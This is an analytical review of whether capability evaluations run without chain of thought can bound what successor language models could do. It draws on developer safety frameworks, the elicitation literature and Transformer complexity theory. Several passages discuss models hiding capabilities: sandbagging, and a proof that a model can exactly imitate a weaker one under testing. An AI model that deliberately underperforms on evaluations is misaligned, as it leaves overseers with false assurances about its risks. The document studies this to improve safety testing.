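# Whether evaluations without reasoning scaffolds can bound the capabilities of successor models

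## What is being tested, and what a bound would mean

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers of large language models run these tests before releasing a model, and some test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to agree on that level while they design the test, because a dispute about it does far more damage once the results are in. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls promises that depend on such thresholds "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might promise to pause further training or improve its security if a model reaches the threshold.

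An evaluation's result depends on how testers run the model as well as on the model itself. They may require an immediate answer or let the model write out its reasoning first, and they may give it a command line or take the best of fifty attempts. Without such help, a model will often score lower than it could. This does little harm if everyone remembers it, but it matters a good deal when a developer relies on the low score to decide how to treat its next model, which users will run with all the help they can get.

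### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run of the network, from the input text to the next token, is a forward pass. The network's layers run in order, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform. The program then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. This describes the Transformer, the standard design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a recurrent network, which carries internal states forward from token to token, could work through long sequences of steps without writing them down.

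Chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, give the example of 42 + 79. A model may write only "121", or it may first add 2 and 9, carry the 1, and add up the tens. A user can ask for such working in a prompt, or the developer can train the model to produce it unasked. A no-CoT evaluation requires the model to answer without writing any reasoning tokens first. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this restriction to that on a student who fails at a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 100 without CoT and 45 with it, its CoT gain on that test is 25 percentage points.

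A reasoning scaffold is any run-time help with reasoning, such as a prompt that asks for chain of thought (CoT), a reasoning mode that the user switches on, or repeated sampling, in which the tester asks the same question many times and selects an answer. All of these draw on the inference budget, the computation (usually counted in tokens) that a model may use on one task. Removing one scaffold leaves the others in place, so a tester who forbids CoT but keeps the best of many answers is still using a scaffold. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip their long thinking stage and scored them by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. As k grew, the models did as well as they did with thinking, or better.

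An agent scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and many turns. A bare model can read faulty code and propose a fix, but with a scaffold it can also run the code, read the error message and try again.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists as methods careful prompts, outside tools, a choice among several candidate responses, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning (further training) as elicitation. Its target is the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would attempt.

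The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed in a test and how the same model performs under better elicitation. It can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. When Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

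### Four cells, of which the test fills one

A successor model is a later model from the same developer. The developer may have made it through more pretraining (the long first stage, on a very large body of text), new post-training (the shorter, later stages that shape how the model behaves), or both. The present model and its successor can each be considered with and without CoT, which gives four quantities.

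| | Without CoT | With CoT |
|---|---|---|
| **Present model** | The result of a no-CoT evaluation | Open to measurement today, by a second test |
| **Successor model** | Unknown until the successor exists | Unknown until the successor exists; a safety decision about the next model needs an upper bound here |

Two routes lead from the top left cell to the bottom right one:

- successor with CoT = present without CoT + *present model's CoT gain* + *progress between the models, measured with CoT*
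- successor with CoT = present without CoT + *progress between the models, measured without CoT* + *successor's CoT gain*

Of the four terms in italics, only the present model's CoT gain can be measured in advance. A developer that runs only no-CoT tests on each generation does not have even that. It knows the trend in no-CoT scores and must assume the rest. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100, the present model solves 20 without CoT, and the successor will solve 28 without CoT. If CoT adds 25 tasks to the successor's score, it reaches 53 and stays below the threshold. If CoT adds 40, it reaches 68 and is well past the threshold, although the no-CoT score rose by only 8.

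Some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. Effective compute is a common measure of the gap between two models. It is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so ten times the computation with an algorithm twice as efficient counts as a factor of twenty.

### One score, read three ways

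Take the invented score of 20 out of 100, with the threshold at 60.

A score read as a lower bound means that the present model's true ability is at least that high. This remains true even if someone gets a score of 30 with a better prompt.

As an upper bound, the score means that the model's true ability is no higher than that, whatever prompt, tool or budget anyone tries. This is the reading that would let a developer go without the stronger safeguards. A single run of the same model that scores 30 would refute it. Capping the successor with CoT would require the even broader claim that nothing the developer does before the next test will raise the score to 60.

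A prediction based on the score is an estimate with a stated error, for example that the successor will solve 53 tasks with CoT, with a 90% chance that the result falls between 43 and 63. If the successor then solves 65, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone misused the estimate, since it allowed for a miss one time in ten. A developer can still act on a prediction if it keeps a safety margin (also called a safety buffer), which is a required distance between the test result and the threshold to cover progress before the next test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this combination, treating results as lower bounds and keeping the margins conservative. How much protection the margin gives depends on how good the estimate of future progress behind it is.

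Statistics can supply a limited kind of upper bound. If a model fails in all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 3% rate would fail all 100 only about one time in twenty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) builds on this result, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. But the 3% bound applies only to further attempts with the same sort of task, the same prompt and the same budget. It does not bound the success rate once chain-of-thought reasoning is switched on. Open Philanthropy's stated aim for the field is similarly restricted to reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets".

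### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A model can do a task if at least one way of running it succeeds, so claiming that it cannot means claiming that every way would fail, including those nobody has invented. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that completing a task conclusively establishes a capability, while failing is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one test does not establish a capacity, and Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, asks testers to look for solutions that a model may have memorised from its training data and for tasks where a lucky guess scores well. Testers can address these problems by writing new tasks and running the test again.

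Failures are harder to interpret. METR's guidelines sort them by whether more elicitation would help. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix, as when the testing program cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Even so, METR allows that a "real" failure may come from inadequate scaffolding, and it presents the scheme as informed guesswork, not confirmed by experiment. The guidelines also include CoT in the minimum scaffold that any model should have. By that standard, a no-CoT evaluation is under-elicited, and its failures cannot support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

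Google DeepMind's paper concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, asks for documentation of the elicitation, an independent review of it, and transcripts of the runs. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart allow that a workable upper bound is possible in principle, since evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, but they do not think that current evaluations come close.

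All this assumes that the model does its best. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and proves a version of this claim for models that hide what they can do. If a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, it can in principle imitate a weaker model exactly, and harder questions will not expose it. The proof concerns only the distinctions a model can draw, which are necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. It establishes that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find one. Even so, the proof shows that anyone who infers from failed tests that a model lacks a capability has to assume the model was cooperating.

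### When reasoning is part of the training

When a scaffold is a line in the prompt, testing without it means leaving that line out. "Without a scaffold" is less clear for reasoning models, which Millière and Rathkopf describe as language models that have had further post-training, typically on curated examples of CoT and then with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Such a model writes out reasoning because of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Mahran distinguishes two boundaries that an evaluator can draw, one around the bare model and one around the deployed system with its prompt, tools and scaffold. A reasoning model's CoT falls inside both, so a no-CoT evaluation has to suppress something the model normally does.

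Attempts to suppress a model's reasoning often fail. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the usual methods are to force the thinking section to be empty or to fill it with a sentence declaring the thinking finished, and that models sometimes resume reasoning anyway. Lei and colleagues measured how often this happens in six widely used models, using a second model to judge whether the text before the answer contained an inference. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. The researchers then strictly instructed five models, all with thinking fully disabled, to output only the answer. The share of bare answers to open-ended questions rose from near zero to roughly 40%, and mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Most responses still contained something besides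 the answer, so answering immediately may reduce accuracy by more than 15 points.

A score from a reasoning model with its thinking mode off may therefore belong in neither column of the table. It is too high for a true no-CoT score if the model reasoned in its answer. It could also be too low if the unfamiliar format hurts the performance of a model trained on long reasoning. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that a reasoning model with an empty thinking section stayed about as accurate as usual on relatively simple problems and did slightly better on the simplest, which gives some reason to discount the second concern for easy problems. But the model could still reason in its answer, so this is not a clean test of answering immediately. It is safer to count an evaluation as no-CoT only if someone has checked the outputs.

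### When the successor is no larger

A successor model may be bigger than its predecessor, or it may be the same base model (the network produced by pretraining) with new post-training. Post-training can teach a model to make good use of CoT, as it did for the reasoning models that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms or new post-training enhancements could give rise to dangerous capabilities even if total training computation stays constant. Open Philanthropy's definition of those enhancements covers changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning, and changes in how the model is used, such as scaffolds and prompts.

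Post-training that improves a model's written reasoning could leave its no-CoT score almost unchanged. For example, the no-CoT score might go from 20 to 21 while the score with CoT went from 45 to 70. A developer that tracked only the table's no-CoT column would conclude that little had changed. A rule that requires new tests after a given increase in pretraining computation would also miss the change, because it came from post-training.

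Whether a no-CoT score can support a decision about a successor depends on three questions. How large is the CoT gain on the tasks that matter for safety? Is that gain stable across model generations, or can developers at least predict how it will change? Can any test of the current model, with or without CoT, set an upper bound on a successor's capabilities?

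## How developers test for capability thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025 to February 2026. The company has since replaced that version with a looser document, but the older text sets out the full process from a threshold's wording to a decision, so it shows where a test without chain of thought (CoT) could affect the outcome.

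### From the wording to the decision

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When version 2.2 took effect, the default was ASL-2, which included security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 added defences against persistent attempts to misuse a model and against theft of its weights by non-state attackers, such as criminal groups. The capability thresholds determined when a model had to move up a level.

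The CBRN-3 threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. An appendix defines this help more exactly by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The appendix is also slightly stricter than the summary, because help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon is enough to reach the threshold.

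In footnotes, Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It worked from a list of specific capabilities of concern, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with organizations such as government AI safety institutes. Outsiders could therefore read what a model must not be able to do, but not which test results would convince Anthropic that it could.

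A model reaches Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. Such a model would need ASL-3 security, and Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level.

Testing began with a preliminary assessment, which asked only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full set of tests. If it wasn't, Anthropic needed to do no further testing. If it was, a comprehensive assessment followed. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The showing had four parts:

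- a map of the most likely and most serious threats
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers could not draw those skills out of it
- a forecast of how results might improve before the next round

Staff compiled the findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the findings showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. If they didn't, Anthropic had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold by applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

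This default is sensible because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. An inconclusive result led to stronger safeguards, so the company could not benefit from testing badly and then citing the lack of proof. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which it can neither show that models are close to a threshold nor rule it out. However, the protection works only if decision-makers recognise that a result is inconclusive, and they may mistake a low score from a poorly elicited model for a conclusive result.

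The showing is also worded as a prediction, not an upper bound. "Unlikely" allows for error, and "surprising" excludes advances that nobody foresaw. The policy included headroom in case customers fine-tuned the model, or someone stole and modified it, in the months after testing. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. That definition excludes Anthropic's own unpublished training methods, which it would use to build a successor. For successors, the policy relied on the forecast and the rules for retesting.

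### What the policy required of testers

Under the elicitation clause, Anthropic had to demonstrate that its researchers, given enough resources for their results to be extrapolated to realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They therefore had to test versions without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to "consider the possible performance increase" from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

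The clause does not mention CoT, but its standard is hard to reconcile with a no-CoT evaluation, because any attacker can ask a model to reason step by step and most would do so by default. Testers also had to check that results came from the model's capabilities and not from the design of the test, and when a test forbids reasoning, part of any low score comes from its design.

But the clause required testers only to *consider* what scaffolding and expert prompting might add, although they had to *perform* the basic fine-tuning. A team could therefore satisfy the wording by estimating the CoT gain instead of measuring it. The clause also refers to extrapolation, which allows for the possibility that testers may have fewer resources than an attacker and will have to reason from a weaker test to a stronger setting.

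In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that testers had left basic elicitation methods out of some evaluations, including CoT prompts and best-of-N sampling (keeping the best of N answers) (public policy history, Anthropic, 2026). The company listed this among the instances in which it had not met the full letter of its requirements. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, noted that its internal Capability Report had disclosed the limitations, and began to track such gaps systematically.

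This is direct evidence that a real threshold assessment has included tests without CoT prompting, but it is less informative about how much harm that did. The review does not identify the evaluations or estimate how far the scores would have risen, so outsiders cannot check the judgement that the risk was low.

### An easier test in place of a hard one

A direct test for AI R&D-4 would have to cover everything a junior researcher does. Version 2.2 allowed a simpler test, under which Anthropic would consider both of its AI research thresholds ruled out if a model could not autonomously perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. The reasoning was that a model that could not do such tasks could not replace a researcher.

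The argument assumes that the harder job requires the easier skill, which seems safe enough here, and that the model lacks the easier skill. If testers withheld CoT and the model failed the programming tasks for that reason alone, the second assumption would be false, and Anthropic would have ruled out two thresholds because of a restriction in its own test. An easier proxy saves testers from building the harder test, but they still have to elicit the model properly on the proxy.

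If a model succeeded at the checkpoint, Anthropic had to start testing for the full AI R&D-4 threshold, publish an update and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. Success did not by itself mean that the model had reached the threshold. In the policy's first version, similar abilities had been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic changed this in October 2024 after concluding that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

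The shortcut stops being useful once models can do the easier tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

### When a new model needs a new test

The three generations of the policy handle later progress quite differently.

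| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to assess again** | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
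| **Elicitation** | A fixed effort, such as 1% of compute | Match the efforts of realistic attackers | No specific requirement |
| **Allowance for progress** | A sixfold buffer in effective compute | Informal forecasts | Plans for continued monitoring |

In the first version, the buffer was large enough to cover the growth allowed between tests. A test with a sixfold buffer should trigger while a model still needs six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. A model that narrowly avoids triggering it can then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

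Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. According to the review of the first year, the evaluations in one domain had never been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this was acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

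Anthropic said it lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. Its last round under the old rule finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. More time between rounds can produce a better measurement of the present model, but it also leaves more time for new methods to make that measurement obsolete.

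Version 2.2 used two triggers because effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, covers only part of what makes a model more capable. It is based on a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks. If *f*(*C*) is the score that a baseline design reaches with training compute *C*, then a new model with score *s* has the effective compute at which *f*(*C*) = *s*. Dividing this by the baseline model's own compute gives the factor by which effective compute has risen. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question.

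A measure of this kind stays at 1 when the same base model gets new post-training, even if that training teaches the model to reason far better. Anthropic had no metric for such improvements, so it counted them in calendar time. A footnote places improved prompting and agent scaffolding in the same category. A successor that met neither trigger got no full assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one, so the previous model's result in effect stood for it too.

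The policy's figures allow the two triggers to be compared. To define another threshold, Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from post-training enhancements. It called the last figure an informal estimate. At that rate, six months of post-training enhancements raise effective compute about 1.7-fold, well under the fourfold rise that triggers a test. Computation and algorithms together grow nearly twelvefold a year, so they take almost seven months to produce a fourfold rise. On average, then, the six-month rule would trigger a test sooner. But a single large advance, such as training models to reason at length, could deliver several years' worth of average post-training gains at once.

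Version 2.2 also used measurements of unfinished models. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company committed not to train another of comparable or greater capability. It would monitor the new model during pretraining and pause if its effective compute reached that of the earlier one. This is a fair comparison of pretrained models, but a slightly weaker base model with much better reasoning training could still be the more capable of the two when released.

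### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

No-CoT evaluation is easiest with question sets, which are lists of problems with known answers, because testers can require the model to answer immediately. A program can pose the problems and mark the answers, and each run takes little compute, so testers can use a question set on every new version of a model, including unfinished ones. Withholding CoT is also somewhat tempting, since short answers take less compute and are simpler to mark.

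In agent tasks, such as the two-to-eight-hour software tasks, the model works toward a goal in an agent scaffold. Withholding CoT is difficult in these tasks. Testers can switch off a reasoning mode, but the model still writes commands, reads the results and writes more commands, and it can reason in code comments. Banning all intermediate text would remove most of the task.

In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. CBRN-3 describes such a comparison, but testers cannot run it literally because they cannot let volunteers spend a year building a weapon, and they cannot easily limit a control group to the internet as it was in 2023. They have to substitute safer tasks, such as writing a plan or doing harmless laboratory work. Participants would normally use the model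 as a product, with reasoning on if the product offers it, so a trial with reasoning off would measure the uplift from a product that no attacker would choose.

Cost tends to determine which tests a developer runs often. OpenAI planned to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives", according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is reasonable if the cheap tests are sensitive enough to show when a rigorous one is needed. But cheap tests that leave out reasoning may miss the kind of improvement that should prompt a rigorous test.

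### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 (2026) has no equivalent of the old elicitation clause and does not require testers to match a realistic attacker, remove refusals or consider the effect of scaffolding. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It commits instead to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publishing its evaluations, results and reasoning in Risk Reports.

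A Risk Report can describe excellent elicitation, but its readers have to judge the testing on its merits, without a written standard like the loose one in version 2.2. External reviewers could help, and Anthropic wants them to know how capability evaluations can mislead. But the company promises a full external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has redactions that would stop an outsider from assessing its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees some of the company's decisions, can also request one.

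The rule on later models has also become less exact. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it must produce an analysis within 30 days. Neither requirement defines "significantly" with a number. This could improve on the fourfold rule, since a leap in reasoning ability counts however the developer achieved it, but it could also be worse because the company has to notice the leap first.

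Anthropic's threshold for automated research now includes a forecast. The company will consider the threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, likely as a result of automating research. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, so that a field that had been advancing ninefold a year would advance about 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automating research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. No test of a single model, with or without CoT, could establish all of this.

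OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level in biology and chemistry requires stronger security and, if the company releases it, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the document for not going into the details of the capability evaluations. However, in a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, OpenAI says it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound.

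Some areas do not yet have tests that could support a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts these in "Research Categories", for which the company is still developing elicitation techniques and threat models. They include long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

OpenAI applied the framework to its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that recent internal evaluations and expert assessments of the unreleased model could not rule out the Critical level. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met that level. By OpenAI's description, this means that "with the right tools and access" Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without a human directing each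 step. Because this threshold applies to the model together with its tools, a failure by the model without tools would not show that it falls below the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for both OpenAI's internal practice and the new document.

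### Whether developers rely on results without chain of thought

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule under which a score obtained without chain-of-thought (CoT) is enough to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked CoT prompting, which it treated as a shortcoming to correct. Measurements that leave out reasoning have been used more regularly to decide whether a model needs testing at all, as effective compute was under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

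OpenAI has proposed giving such a measurement a larger role. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards across the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggested using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" to set common benchmarks. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

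Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing the real tokens before it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Each prediction comes from a single forward pass, and the model writes nothing of its own in between. Perplexity is therefore a no-CoT measurement by construction, although the text may happen to contain a human author's working.

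Comparing models by perplexity avoids most of the usual disputes about elicitation, because there is no prompt to improve and no refusal to train away. But perplexity cannot capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges this and says that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published for its own models.

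The proposal uses "other evaluations" alongside perplexity, and nobody has adopted it as a rule yet. But perplexity might barely change when a developer gives an existing base model new reasoning training. A shared threshold would catch that successor only if developers reran the other evaluations after the new training and let the model reason during them.

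## What chain of thought adds to a single forward pass

Chain of thought might help a model by reminding it of a method, by giving it more time to compute, or by storing results that it can build on. These explanations make different predictions about which tasks gain the most. If storage is the main benefit, evaluating a model without chain of thought should lower its scores most on tasks with many dependent steps.

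### Why a written token adds depth

Each layer of a Transformer processes every position in the text at once. A layer can read what the layer below it produced at the same position and all earlier ones, so information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 41 can use a result that first appears in layer 40, but layer 3 cannot, even at a later position. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform about 80 steps in sequence before it answers, however long the question is.

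Writing a token removes this restriction, because the token re-enters at the bottom layer and the next pass can start from the last one's result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A chain of *t* tokens allows about *t* further rounds of dependent computation. With 80 layers and 500 tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps grows from about 80 to about 40,000. However, an essay titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the written tokens a bottleneck, because anything one round passes to the next must go through them.

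For example, suppose five balls, A to E, are in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. Which ball ends up third?

| Places swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 4 | A E D C B |
| 3 and 5 | A E B C D |

A model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each new row. The five-hundredth swap is no harder than the first, and the model can read the answer, B, off the last row.

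In a single pass, the model has to get from the list of swaps to the answer within its layers. If it carries out one swap per layer, it runs out of layers on a long list. A quicker method is to merge neighbouring swaps into combined rearrangements, all at the same time, and then merge those, halving the list in each round. Eight swaps then take three rounds and a thousand take ten. A deep network could in principle handle quite long lists this way, but it would have to learn in training how any two of the 120 possible rearrangements combine, and learn to apply that knowledge in successive groups of layers. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a fixed number of layers will eventually be too few unless there is a better shortcut. Most complexity theorists think there isn't one, though nobody has proved it.

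Li and colleagues trained small Transformers on essentially this task. Without CoT, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. Models that learned to write out the partial results solved it. The researchers also trained models to predict the same partial results without ever feeding them back in, and these models failed. This control makes it unlikely that the chains helped only by supplying more information during training. However, to save computation, the team scored the CoT models on predicting each token of a correct chain rather than on generating whole chains unaided.

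### The theorems and their assumptions

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study what a Transformer with a fixed number of layers could compute with ideal weights. Their results depend on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
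| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with very little memory (the class L), so at most a slight gain |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the balls |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

A circuit in TC⁰ can have many gates working side by side, including gates that take a majority vote, but the number of layers of gates must stay the same as the input grows. The general result, for *t* written tokens, is

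TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²),

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. Anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in *t* steps, some Transformer can do with *t* tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce Transformer's *t*-token computation in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

The proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The left-hand inclusion also needs three idealisations: attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, a rule that no position attends to itself, and a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation step. The right-hand inclusion holds without them. The claim that CoT of linear length adds power depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of depth proportional to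 log *n* can solve. Tracking the balls is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth solution would refute the conjecture.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simulating circuits. They prove that a Transformer can simulate any Boolean circuit with *T* gates by generating *T* tokens, writing one gate's value per token and looking up earlier values as needed. The network needs only constant precision, and its width needs to grow only with log *n*, where *n* is the input length. But the theorem allows different weights for each input length, whereas real models use the same weights for all lengths. For a Transformer without CoT that rounds to a constant number of bits after every operation, they prove a tighter limit than TC⁰. Such a Transformer cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of ones.

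*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results still place Transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that Transformers with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

Unlike most capability evaluations, these theorems give a true upper bound that also applies to models nobody has built yet. But the bound is useful only for answers given without CoT. Once the model can write polynomially many tokens, the bound expands to all of P, which includes nearly everything that ordinary software does. Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would probably be intractable in practice, but a safety case could not rely on this, because it reflects the compute required rather than a limit on the model's ability.

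The theorems also don't determine how much a trained model gains from CoT. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but test questions have a particular length, and a model may have enough layers to handle them. They also describe what a model could do with ideal weights, which training may never find, so a real model can fail at problems well inside TC⁰, or write a long chain and still go wrong. The impossibility results only rule out solving a problem correctly on every input, so a model can still score well on a test with shortcuts that work for most of the questions.

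Recurrent networks do not have the fixed-depth limit, and neither do some Transformer variants. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their own internal states. With the same number of iterations, they can reproduce any deterministic computation possible with CoT. If a successor had this design, forbidding written reasoning would no longer remove its extra serial steps, and its no-CoT score would not be comparable with its predecessor's.

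### Filler tokens: more width without more depth

Researchers can separate the effect of serial steps from that of extra computation by replacing the chain of thought with meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Each dot gives the network another position to compute at but carries no results back to the bottom layer, so the dots add parallel computation without adding serial depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a Transformer stays inside TC⁰ even with polynomially many filler tokens.

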